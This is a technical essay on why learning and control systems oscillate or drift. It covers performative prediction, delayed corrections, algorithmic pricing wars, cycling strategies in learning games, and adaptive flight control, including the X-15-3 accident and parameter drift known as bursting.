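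For squared error with predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, fitting to all past data gives an average regret of at most (ln T + 1)/T after T rounds. This bound is 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.001 after 10,000. The hardness result doesn't apply to the theorem because the theorem concerns a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. The proof requires a bounded loss, so the theorem doesn't apply to predictions that can grow without limit.

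Ten thousand deployments may be unrealistic. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year. Their newer method repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible solutions. For a model with d parameters and an error tolerance of ε, it needs about d ln(1/ε) deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. With 10 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, this is around 70, compared with 1,000 to 1,000,000 for the no-regret approach, depending on the shape of the loss. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is small.

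They also connect mixtures to the older idea of a single stable model. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in a slightly stricter kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model. This holds even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can fail.

A stable mixture may not stop the swings that people experience. In the threshold example, the predictions approach one half but alternate between exactly one half and slightly more, so the outcome still alternates between 1 and 0. A school using such a model would keep switching extra help on and off for the same kind of student. The theorem guarantees only that, on average over time, no fixed prediction would have been much more accurate.

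A stable outcome can also be a bad one. Suppose a platform's predictions can't exceed 60 minutes, and a video's watch time is 10 minutes plus twice the prediction, up to the same limit. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives predictions of 10, 30 and then 60, where they stop rising only because of the limit. The final model is stable and perfectly accurate, but it would give the same prediction to every video that reached the limit.

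Even without a runaway, the stable model may not have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In a version with invented numbers, a customer has a 70% chance of buying if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, where the forecast equals the chance of buying. Yet a forecast of 83% has a lower expected squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. This forecast overstates the chance of buying, which is now 77%, but it also makes customers' decisions more predictable.

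Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the lowest-loss model when the model's influence on the data is weak and the loss is strongly curved. Without such conditions, this is not guaranteed in general, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* notes that in the worst cases stable solutions have the highest possible loss. The lowest loss is also not always the better aim, because a system can reduce its loss by making people more predictable, as the coin example shows.

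### Corrections that arrive late

A correction of the right size can still cause oscillation if it is based on old information. ARPANET routers chose routes using delays measured in the previous period. A bank may also act on old information, since it can take years to learn whether a borrower repays.

Suppose a system corrects its decision in each round by a fraction k of the error it observed d rounds earlier. If eₜ is the error in round t, then

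$$e_{t+1}=e_t-k\,e_{t-d}$$

The error dies out only if k is above 0 and below

$$2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right)$$

At this limit, the system keeps correcting for an error it has already removed, so the error repeats in a cycle that neither grows nor shrinks and lasts 4d + 2 rounds. For example, with a delay of one round and k equal to 1, an error that starts at 1 runs 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and then repeats.

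| Delay in rounds | Largest stable correction | Length of the cycle at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 5 | 0.28 | 22 rounds |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 rounds |

A system that corrects half of the observed error each round reduces an error of 1 to below 0.01 in seven rounds if there is no delay. With a delay of five rounds, the error reaches −2.25 after seven rounds and 4.6 after seventeen, and the swings keep growing.

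Feedback strength and delay add to each other's effect. In the road example, a forecast that is one minute too high reduces the actual road delay by 1.2 minutes, so the observed error is 2.2 minutes. Moving the forecast halfway towards the observed road delay therefore corrects it by 1.1 times its distance from the stable point. A correction of that size is safe without feedback delay, where the limit is 2 times the distance, but not with a feedback delay of one round, where the limit is 1. With a feedback delay of five rounds, the service could move its forecast at most 13% of the way towards the observed road delay in each round.

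Smaller corrections restore stability but slow the system down. With a delay of five rounds, k has to stay at or below about 0.067 to avoid any overshoot, and the error then shrinks by about a sixth per round at best. A system that must follow rapid changes in the outside world may need to correct errors faster than that. If engineers can shorten the delay, they can safely use larger corrections.

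Delay also increases worst-case regret, and no learning rule can avoid this. Suppose rewards change unpredictably every six rounds and stay the same in between. If each result arrives five rounds late, the system learns nothing about a block of six rounds until the block is over. Over T rounds, it effectively makes T/6 decisions, each with six times as much at stake. Worst-case regret grows as the square root of the number of decisions, so here it grows as 6√(T/6) = √(6T). For a delay of d rounds, it grows as √((d + 1)T).

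A simple method, analysed by Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich in 2002, matches this rate when the system eventually sees the result of every action. It runs d + 1 copies of a no-regret algorithm in rotation, so each copy receives its last result before its next turn. With a delay of five rounds, worst-case regret is about 2.4 times as high as without delay. A system with partial feedback has less information, so it cannot improve on that rate of growth. The average regret per round still tends to zero, so the delay slows learning but does not prevent it.

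The oscillation is a condition-dependent failure because, under a given updating rule, it appears only when feedback strength, correction size or delay passes a threshold.

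## Competing learners: strategies that cycle

Drivers' reactions to a traffic forecast can make the forecast swing. When two automated systems compete, each reacts to the other, and together they can produce absurd results even if neither learns. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) describes watching this happen in April 2011 to the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book about fruit-fly development. Two sellers on Amazon, profnath and bordeebook, were offering new copies. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

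Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days. At that rate, a price of $135 would take about seven weeks to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93. The day after the peak, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed, to $134.97. According to Eisen, bordeebook used the higher multiplier because it had no copy and needed a margin to buy one if a customer ordered it.

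Neither seller's program was learning, since each applied a fixed multiplier whether or not the book sold. Prices kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If bordeebook had used a multiplier of 1.001, prices would have fallen by about 0.07% a day. A maximum price in either program would also have stopped the rise.

### Price cycles among Amazon sellers

Most repricing software on Amazon undercuts the cheapest rival by a small amount. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the economist Leon Musolff found that sellers who started using a repricing tool cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. When two undercutting programs compete, they can push the price down to the lowest level their owners allow. The companies that sell these tools have therefore added "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to encourage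 rivals to raise theirs.

Suppose two programs start at $20 and undercut each other by a cent at a time. When the price reaches $15, one of them jumps back to $20. The other then undercuts $20 instead of $15, and the price starts falling again. Musolff finds that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted this resetting strategy. Musolff's model suggests that the average price over such a cycle will be the monopoly price. Cycles were relatively rare, however, even in a sample of products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

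The sellers in these markets may be happy with a cycle, and someone configured the program that produces it. But learning programs can cycle without anyone intending it.

### A goalkeeper and a striker who both learn

Suppose a goalkeeper and a striker face each other repeatedly. Each chooses left or right, and the keeper saves the shot if both choose the same side. This is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The only equilibrium in this game is for both players to choose each side half the time.

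Let x be the keeper's probability of diving left minus one half, and y the striker's probability of shooting left minus one half. The chance of a save is ½ + 2xy. If the striker favours the left, the keeper gains by diving left more often, and if the keeper favours the left, the striker gains by shooting left less often. With gradient updates, both players move a small step in the direction that would improve their own result:

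$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.1\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-0.1\,x_t$$

Squaring and adding these equations gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=1.01\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by about 0.5% a round. If the keeper starts at 60% and the striker at 50%, they circle the equilibrium like this:

| Round | Keeper dives left | Striker shoots left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 49.7% | 39.2% |
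| 32 | 38.3% | 50.6% |
| 48 | 50.9% | 62.7% |
| 63 | 63.7% | 50.1% |

After one lap of 63 rounds, the players are 37% further from equilibrium than when they started. After about 330 rounds, one of them reaches 0% or 100% and becomes completely predictable for a while.

Smaller steps slow the outward drift but do not stop the cycling. With steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1, a lap takes about 628 rounds and ends 3% further out. In the limit of continuous time, the players go round a circle forever. Taking turns also removes the drift in this example. If the striker reacts to the keeper's new strategy instead of the previous one, play stays on a closed loop.

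### Low regret without settling

Both players can have very low regret while they cycle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves this for a large family of methods called "follow the regularized leader". Each player chooses the mix of actions that maximizes total payoff so far minus a penalty for relying on a single action. One choice of penalty gives a version of the gradient updates above, and another gives multiplicative weights, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that increases with the action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

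Their main theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in continuous time that have an interior equilibrium, one in which every action has a positive probability. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. There are two main steps in the proof:

- The researchers describe each player's state by the differences between the actions' total payoffs. A set of starting states keeps the same volume as it moves, so it cannot shrink to a point.
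- A certain quantity stays constant during play, which keeps the states within a bounded region. For the keeper and striker, it is the squared distance from equilibrium.

Poincaré's recurrence theorem then implies that play must keep returning close to where it started. Each player's average regret after time t is still at most a constant divided by t, whatever the opponent does, so low regret is not evidence that the system has settled.

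If some actions appear in no equilibrium, the players gradually abandon them and keep cycling among the others. Play settles only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses just one action in it. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also extend the cycling result to networks of competitors in which each pair plays a zero-sum game.

Learning software changes its strategy in discrete steps, which makes the cycling worse. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the multiplicative weights algorithm moves away from an interior equilibrium and towards the boundary, where at least one action has almost no chance of being chosen. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, play does not stay reasonably close to the equilibrium. Its theorem excludes some special cases, including standard rock-paper-scissors.

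These results assume that players respond to each other's exact probabilities. Real players usually see only the action their opponent took, but *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that strategies still move to the boundary when players learn from sampled actions.

### Why average play can still converge

Averaged over the 63 rounds in the table's example, the keeper dives left 50.0% of the time and the striker shoots left 50.6% of the time. Both averages are close to equilibrium, although the players are away from it in nearly every round.

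This follows from low regret in any two-player zero-sum game. If each player's average regret is at most ε, the keeper's save rate over the whole period is at most ε below the highest that any fixed keeper strategy could have achieved against the striker's average mix. It is also at most ε above the lowest that any fixed striker strategy could have achieved against the keeper's average mix. So if both players used their average mixes, neither could gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. As ε tends to zero, the averages approach equilibrium.

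The argument uses only totals, so it gives no information about the order in which strategies are played. Somebody who needs a good strategy for a zero-sum game can run two learners against each other and save their average strategies. But a company whose program is competing live gets the current strategy, which may be predictable for long periods. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* describes an extreme case in which two players, each with two actions, use gradient updates with a fixed step size. They both randomise in the same round only finitely many times, yet their total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

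Outside zero-sum games, the averages may not converge either. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 for fictitious play. In fictitious play, each player assumes the opponent will choose actions with the same frequencies as in the past, and picks the best response. In a game of the type Shapley used, two players each choose a number from 1 to 3. The first player scores a point if the numbers match. The second scores a point if their number is one ahead of the first player's, with 1 counting as one ahead of 3. Otherwise nobody scores.

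If both players choose 1, the second player eventually switches to 2. The first player keeps choosing 1 until 2 has become the opponent's most frequent number, then switches to 2 as well. The second player later moves to 3, and so on. Each switch requires a new number to overtake an old one in a growing record, so it takes longer every time. In the long run, each spell without a switch lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before. Each new spell therefore makes up almost a third of all rounds played so far, which is enough to keep the average frequencies from settling.

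### Two impossibility theorems

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, rule out a whole class of learning methods, where Shapley's example rules out only one. In their setting, time is continuous, and each player's strategy changes at a rate that depends smoothly on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs. "Uncoupled" means that this rate does not depend on the other players' payoffs. The rule has no randomness and no memory beyond the current strategies.

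Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no such rule always leads to Nash equilibrium, even within a family of games that each have exactly one equilibrium. Leading to equilibrium here means that play converges to it from every starting point and that small deviations from it die out exponentially. The family can be just one specially chosen game and others with almost identical payoffs.

In one example, three players have two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 differently from player 3, and player 3 differently from player 1. In equilibrium, each player chooses each action half the time.

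In the proof, player 3's payoffs determine player 1's equilibrium strategy, because player 1's mix has to leave player 3 indifferent between two actions. If one of player 3's payoffs rises from 1 to 1.1, player 1's equilibrium probability changes from 50% to 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, and the other two players stay at 50%. A rule that converges in this altered game must leave player 1 at rest at 52.4%. But an uncoupled rule adjusts player 1's strategy without using player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at rest at 52.4% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%.

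The same reasoning applies to all three players and to every probability close to 50%, so a player who deviates slightly while the other two are at equilibrium has no tendency to return. The matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium therefore has zeros on its diagonal, which means its eigenvalues add up to zero. Stability would require them all to have negative real parts, which is impossible if their sum is zero.

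Hart and Mas-Colell do not assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so their theorem would still apply if players behaved more sensibly. It would not apply if players knew everyone's payoffs, because they could then compute the equilibrium and move straight towards it. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can work out the other's payoffs from their own, and Hart and Mas-Colell confirm that uncoupled rules can converge in such games.

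Changing the goal also helps, because some uncoupled rules lead to correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do with traffic lights. Adding randomness and memory helps too. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that if a game has a pure equilibrium (one without randomised strategies), players who experiment at random and recall the last two rounds can reach it with probability 1. But this can amount to trying combinations of actions until one works, and 20 players with two actions each have over a million combinations.

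In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), which appeared in 2023 as *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove drop the restriction on information and let the learning rule use everyone's payoffs. The rule need only map the players' current strategies continuously to their next ones, in discrete or continuous time. They prove that for some games, every such rule has long-run behaviour other than Nash equilibrium.

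Under this demanding definition of convergence, every equilibrium of the game must be a resting point, and play must not keep returning to any other point, even with the help of arbitrarily small disturbances. Without the first requirement, a rule could satisfy the definition by moving play toward a single equilibrium from every starting point. No rule can meet both requirements in games whose equilibria form a closed loop. Such a rule would have to pull the whole space of strategies continuously onto the loop, which is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not.

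Such games are unusual, because a slight change in payoffs can break the loop. For approximate equilibria, the researchers prove a version that covers a larger set of games. It is still unknown whether a practical rule could converge in every ordinary game. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that a rule whose steps are easy to compute can converge in every game only if there is an efficient algorithm for finding Nash equilibria, and nobody knows of one.

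### Updates that anticipate the opponent

Neither theorem prevents convergence in the penalty game, and a small change to the update achieves it. The keeper and striker spiral outwards because each reacts to where the other is now, and by the next round the other has moved. Optimistic gradient updates correct for this by assuming that the opponent's latest movement will continue:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.1\,(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-0.1\,(2x_t-x_{t-1})$$

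If the striker's y has just risen from 0.04 to 0.05, for example, the keeper responds as if it were already 0.06. In the long run, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% a round instead of growing by 0.5%. After 1,000 rounds, players who started at 60% and 50% are both within about a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. Larger steps speed up convergence, but at a step of about 0.58 or more, the optimistic method also fails to converge.

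Constantinos Daskalakis and co-authors proved in 2018 that optimistic gradient updates converge in zero-sum games without limits on the strategies. Tengyuan Liang and James Stokes proved convergence in 2019 for a related method, extra-gradient. Both players take a trial step, see how the payoffs would change from the new position, then return and use that information to take the real step. In the penalty game, this also shrinks the distance to equilibrium by about 0.5% a round, but each round requires two evaluations, and the opponent has to cooperate in the trial step.

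The extra evaluation in each round helps when the game itself changes. Suppose the keeper and striker swap roles every round, so that the player who wanted to match now wants to mismatch. The previous round's payoffs are then misleading about the next round's. Plain gradient updates still increase the distance from equilibrium by 0.5% a round, and optimistic updates increase it by about 1.5%. Extra-gradient still reduces it by 0.5%, because it makes both evaluations in the same round.

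Optimism can also backfire in a game that doesn't change. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* tracks how the volume of a small set of starting states changes under multiplicative weights and under its optimistic version. In zero-sum games, the plain version spreads nearby states apart, which makes long-term prediction hopeless, while the optimistic version draws them together. In coordination games, where players share interests, the effects reverse. An engineer therefore needs to know which kind of game a program is playing before choosing a version, but a company that sets prices against rivals may not know this.

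In two-player zero-sum games, whether strategies cycle depends on the update rule, and optimistic updates can remove the cycling. But no rule that meets the conditions of either impossibility theorem can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game.

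## Adaptive flight control: instability after long quiet periods

Competing programs can destabilise each other, but a learning system can also become unstable without an opponent, sometimes after working well for a long time. Engineers know this problem from adaptive controllers, which steer a physical system and adjust their own settings based on how it responds. The US Air Force began studying them for aircraft in the 1950s because a control surface that turns an aircraft sharply in dense air has almost no effect near the edge of space.

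In an example with invented numbers, a controller multiplies each observed error by a gain of 5, and at high altitude the control surfaces produce a tenth of the commanded movement. Each step then removes half of the error. In dense air, where the surfaces are ten times as effective, the same gain would make each correction five times as large as the error, and the aircraft would swing more widely with every step. A fixed gain of 0.5 would be safe in dense air but would remove only 5% of the error per step at high altitude.

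### A controller that worked at the edge of oscillation

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 compared the aircraft's turning rate with the rate the pilot had commanded, which was smoothed to give the response the designers wanted. The controller's gain determined how strongly the control surfaces reacted to the difference.

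The MH-96 raised its gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The oscillation appeared at a lower gain in dense air than in thin air, so the controller could stay close to the highest stable gain throughout a flight without measuring speed or air density.

The X-15-3 flew 65 times with this controller, reaching 354,200 feet. NASA found that the aircraft responded nearly the same way in almost all flight conditions where the air was dense enough for its control surfaces to work, and that the designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data. But the pilot's commands and stray signals could reduce the gain at the wrong moment. The gain could also rise above the stable limit, and slack in the mechanical parts and limits on the electrical signals then sometimes made the aircraft's motions grow.

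### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams, the pilot, died on the 65th flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies the crash as the only aerospace flight accident in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew. The controller contributed mainly at the end of a longer sequence of events, which *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs.

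| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15-3 leaves its carrier aircraft |
| 10:31:07 | Electrical arcing begins in an experiment on the wing |
| 10:31:40 | Adams starts a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the small steering rockets |
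| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 drives the control surfaces into violent oscillation |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing set off the accident. The arcing came from equipment that managers had not required anyone to test under flight conditions, and it left Adams without reliable control for nearly three minutes. Ground controllers saw erratic data and acknowledged his reports of malfunctions, but kept telling him the flight looked good. If they had aborted the mission, he could very likely have recovered.

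The evidence for disorientation is weaker. The official accident board speculated that Adams was prone to a form of it, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that it impaired his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They point instead to his heavy workload and an attitude display with two modes. After switching to manual control, he appears to have responded to the display as if it were in its usual mode, although he had selected the other one.

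The controller did cause the final oscillation, whose loads broke up the aircraft. It moved the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, which was too slow to keep up with its commands. Corrections therefore arrived late, and late corrections can sustain an oscillation, as they did in network routing. Barshi and colleagues think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96, as he was supposed to, when he took manual control.

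*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) examines whether a modern adaptive controller could have saved the aircraft. A conference version of the analysis, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), describes a simulation in which the right-hand tail surface suddenly loses 80% of its effect. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading with a reconstructed MH-96, then entered a spin and developed a self-sustaining oscillation (a limit cycle). It completed the flight with a newer controller designed to allow for weakened control surfaces and their limited range.

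The researchers assumed the 80% loss and had no recorded flight data from the accident. Their simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive wing-rocking and the recovery from the spin. The simulation does show that the newer controller handles one severe fault better than the old one. The paper's claim that modern controllers would have made every X-15 flight safe goes well beyond that result, since the simulation did not include a misread display or ground controllers who let the flight continue.

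### Drift while the output stays calm

The MH-96 adjusted its gain by watching for oscillation. Many later adaptive controllers instead estimate how the system behaves and base their commands on the estimate. These can become unstable without any equipment fault, as a small example shows. Suppose a system's output would be a times its previous output, plus the controller's input and a constant disturbance of 0.1. The controller tries to hold the output at zero by subtracting its estimate of a, written â, times the previous output:

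$$y_{t+1}=(a-\hat a_t)\,y_t+0.1,\qquad \hat a_{t+1}=\hat a_t+0.1\,y_t\,y_{t+1}$$

The second equation is the learning rule. If a positive output follows another positive output, the controller has apparently subtracted too little, so it raises its estimate. If the sign changes, it has apparently subtracted too much, so it lowers the estimate. This rule would be sensible if there were no disturbance.

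Now suppose the estimate starts at the correct value. The disturbance makes the output 0.1 at this step and the next. The product of the two outputs is 0.01, so the estimate rises by 0.001 and is no longer correct. The same thing happens at the next step, and the estimate keeps rising.

| Steps | Amount by which the estimate exceeds a | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 320 | 0.25 | 0.080 |
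| 790 | 0.50 | 0.067 |
| 1,450 | 0.75 | 0.057 |
| 2,330 | 1.00 | 0.050 |

These figures come from treating the slow drift as continuous. When the estimate is too high by E, the output settles near 0.1/(1 + E), and the estimate rises by about 0.001/(1 + E)² per step. The estimate therefore takes about ((1 + E)³ − 1)/0.003 steps to become too high by E.

The controller gets worse at absorbing sudden disturbances throughout the quiet period, even as its output gets closer to zero. An operator who watched only the output would think the controller was improving. Each step multiplies the effect of a disturbance by −E, so disturbances take longer to die out as E approaches 1, just as retraining settles more slowly near its threshold. After roughly 2,300 quiet steps, E passes 1 and any disturbance grows.

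### Why good control removes information

When the output is constant, the controller cannot distinguish a wrong estimate from a disturbance. For example, a steady output of 0.05 could result from a perfect estimate and a disturbance of 0.05, or from an estimate that is too high by 1 and a disturbance of 0.1. The controller could tell these apart only if the output changed, and it is designed to prevent such changes.

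Engineers call signals persistently exciting if they keep varying enough to determine all the unknown quantities. Let φₖ be the list of signals that multiply the unknowns at step k. The signals are persistently exciting if there is a window length N and a number α > 0 such that

$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}\phi_k\phi_k^{\top}\succeq\alpha I\qquad\text{for every }t$$

Here I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that in every window of N steps, every combination of the unknowns affects the data by at least a minimum amount. The condition must hold in every window because an early burst of informative data would not protect a controller that keeps updating for years.

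In the drift example, the unknowns are a and the disturbance, so φ is the pair (y, 1). If y stays at 0.05, every observation gives the same equation, and one equation cannot determine two unknowns. If y alternates between 0.1 and 0.3, two observations are enough to determine both.

The greedy sellers with incomplete learning also ran out of informative data, but their estimates settled on a wrong value. In the drift example, the disturbance keeps pushing the estimate after the useful information is gone. The controller treats the disturbance as evidence about *a*, which is a case of confusion, and this causes oscillation.

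### Bursting

Brian Anderson described the resulting pattern in a 1985 paper on bursting in adaptive systems. A system may behave well for a long time while its estimates drift, then break into large oscillations. The oscillations die away by themselves, and a new quiet period begins.

The oscillation dies away because it gives the learning rule the information it was missing. In the drift example, once the estimate is more than 1 too high, a small ripple in the output grows and changes sign at every step. A ripple of 0.001 when the loop loses stability takes about 180 more steps to reach 0.05. As the ripple grows further, successive outputs have opposite signs, which makes their product negative, so the learning rule lowers the estimate. If the output alternated between 1 and −1, the estimate would fall by 0.1 per step, 400 times as fast as it was rising when the loop became unstable. The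 loop then becomes stable again, the ripple fades, and the drift resumes.

This makes bursting hard to find by testing. A trial of 2,000 steps would show only the improving output, and an engineer who examined the controller shortly after a burst would find a stable loop. Real machines may not survive the burst. An aircraft can break up in a few seconds of oscillation, as the X-15-3 did, although this kind of slow drift did not cause its oscillation.

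### Rohrs's counterexamples

By about 1980, mathematicians had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the real system had the same form as the controller's model and that only the parameter values were unknown. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein challenged the practical value of these proofs in work first presented in 1982 and published in full in 1985.

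Their best-known example is a controller designed for a simple system that responds to inputs at a single rate. The actual system is almost the same, but it also has two much faster responses that the designer ignored. The loop is stable at any negative feedback gain in the simple model, but in the actual system it becomes unstable when the gain exceeds about 17 and begins to oscillate at about 2.6 cycles per second.

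Rohrs and co-authors showed two ways to push the adaptive gains past the limit. One was to command the system to follow a signal with a strong component near that frequency. The other was to command a constant output while a small, regular disturbance affected the measurement, which made the gains drift slowly upwards until the loop became unstable. They concluded that engineers could not rely on the adaptive controllers of the time, because real systems always have disturbances and some fast behaviour that the model leaves out.

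In 1983, Karl Johan Åström interpreted the examples more narrowly, as showing what happens when an engineer runs an adaptive controller on uninformative or badly chosen signals. The controller in the example adjusts two gains, and a constant target determines only one relationship between them, so the gains can drift while the output stays on target. If the target varies slowly in a sufficiently rich way, the gains settle at values that work.

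The two positions are largely compatible. Åström identified a condition under which the controller works, but the older proofs did not require that condition, and an aircraft in steady flight may not satisfy it. The counterexamples therefore refute the claim that the original learning rules were safe in general, but they do not show that all adaptive control is unsafe.

### Dead zones, bounded estimates and test signals

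A dead zone stops the controller from learning when the output is so small that a disturbance could explain it. Suppose the controller in the drift example updates its estimate only after an output larger than 0.12. A correct estimate produces an output of 0.1, so the drift never starts. The controller loses some accuracy, because it would also leave uncorrected an estimate that was up to 0.17 too low. The engineer must also know roughly how large the disturbances are. If the disturbance were above 0.24, the output would still exceed 0.12 when the loop lost stability, so the dead zone would not stop the drift in time.

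Another remedy is to keep the estimate within a range known to contain the true value. If a is between 0.7 and 1.3, and the controller keeps its estimate in the same range, the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.6. The loop then stays stable, and the disturbance of 0.1 can't hold the output above 0.25. In 2013 Heather Hussain, Megumi Matsutani, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky showed that suitable limits on the estimates also keep the loop stable in Rohrs's example. But a range that is too wide may include unstable settings, and damage to the aircraft may move the right setting outside a range that is too narrow.

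A test signal makes the data more informative, whereas dead zones and limits only keep uninformative data from doing harm. Suppose the controller adds a random push of 0.2 or −0.2 to the output at each step, and subtracts this known push before judging its estimate. On average, the estimate settles about 0.18 too high, well short of the unstable value. Pushes of 0.1 would leave it about 0.41 too high. The larger pushes give a better estimate but disturb the output more than the original disturbance did. The small oscillation that the MH-96 maintained was a kind of test signal, because it showed how close the gain was to its limit.

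### Feldbaum's dual control

In 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum posed the question of how large the test signal should be as an optimisation problem. He observed that a controller's input both directs the system and reveals how it behaves, and he called the combined problem dual control. The best input balances immediate control performance against the value of the information for later decisions.

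For example, suppose a system's output is b times its input, the target output is 1, and b is equally likely to be 1 or −1. An input of u has an expected squared error of u² + 1, because the term that depends on the sign of b averages to zero. A controller that minimizes only the current step's expected error therefore chooses 0, which gives a squared error of 1. It learns nothing about b, so it does the same at every later step. An input of 0.1 has a slightly higher expected squared error of 1.01, but if there is no measurement noise, the output reveals the sign of b. The controller can then hit the target exactly from the second step onwards. Over 100 steps, the expected total squared error is 1.01 if the first input is 0.1, compared with 100 if the input is always 0.

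Feldbaum's method finds the best balance by calculating, for every possible input, what the controller might observe, how its beliefs would change, and what it would do next. The number of possibilities grows so quickly that an exact solution is impractical for most real systems. Engineers have therefore looked for simpler forms of exploration.

### When simple exploration is enough

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) shows that a simple method works well when the next state is a linear function of the current state and input, plus random noise, and the cost is a weighted sum of the squared state and squared input. The controller fits a model to its data, computes the best inputs as if the model were correct, and adds random noise to them. It updates the model only at the end of each epoch, and each epoch has twice as many steps as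 the one before.

The method works because a small enough model error ε increases the loss per step only in proportion to ε². The trade-off is therefore the same as for the seller who varies prices to learn the slope of demand. Over T steps, the best noise variance is about 1/√T, which gives a regret on the order of √T.

Over a million steps, this means about 1,000 units of extra cost. An earlier method by Sarah Dean and co-authors explicitly guarded against model errors, but its proven bound on extra cost was proportional to ε instead of ε². That gives regret on the order of T^(2/3), or about 10,000 units over the same million steps. Mania and colleagues describe √T regret as nearly optimal for this problem, so Feldbaum's full calculation could not improve the growth rate by much.

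The result holds only if the model is already fairly accurate, because a controller that relies on a poor model may fail to stabilise the system. Dean's more cautious method tolerates larger errors, so it may be better at the start. The proof also assumes that the system's behaviour stays the same, which allows the controller to explore less as it learns. If an aircraft's response changed with altitude, its controller would need new information throughout the flight.

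### Neural networks in the control loop

A neural network can represent more complicated behaviour than a linear model, but it has more parameters, and uninformative data can leave more of them undetermined. Pintye, Kovács and Lovas (2025), in *Fundamental limitations of online supervised learning in dynamic control loops*, studied this in a simulated data centre. At each step, a controller could add or remove up to ten virtual machines, which are software-based computers that share physical hardware. A neural network predicted how far each choice would leave processor and network use from a target, and the controller took the choice with the smallest predicted deviation. It then updated the neural network from the actual result.

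As the controller improved, it kept the system in a narrower range of conditions, so the network received less varied training data. To counter this, the researchers replaced every third decision with a random one during the first 1,500 steps. They ran each version 100 times with different starting weights and counted a run as failed if its total error exceeded 20,000.

| Network | Failed runs without random decisions | Failed runs with random decisions |
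|---|---|---|
| 42 parameters | 21 | 8 |
| 101 parameters | 26 | 13 |

If the random decisions had no effect, differences this large would occur only about 1% of the time for the smaller network and 2% for the larger one. The larger network's performance gradually worsened again after the random decisions stopped, which suggests that it needed continuing exploration. About three quarters of the runs without any random decisions still succeeded, so failures in this simulation are common but not inevitable, despite the paper's title.

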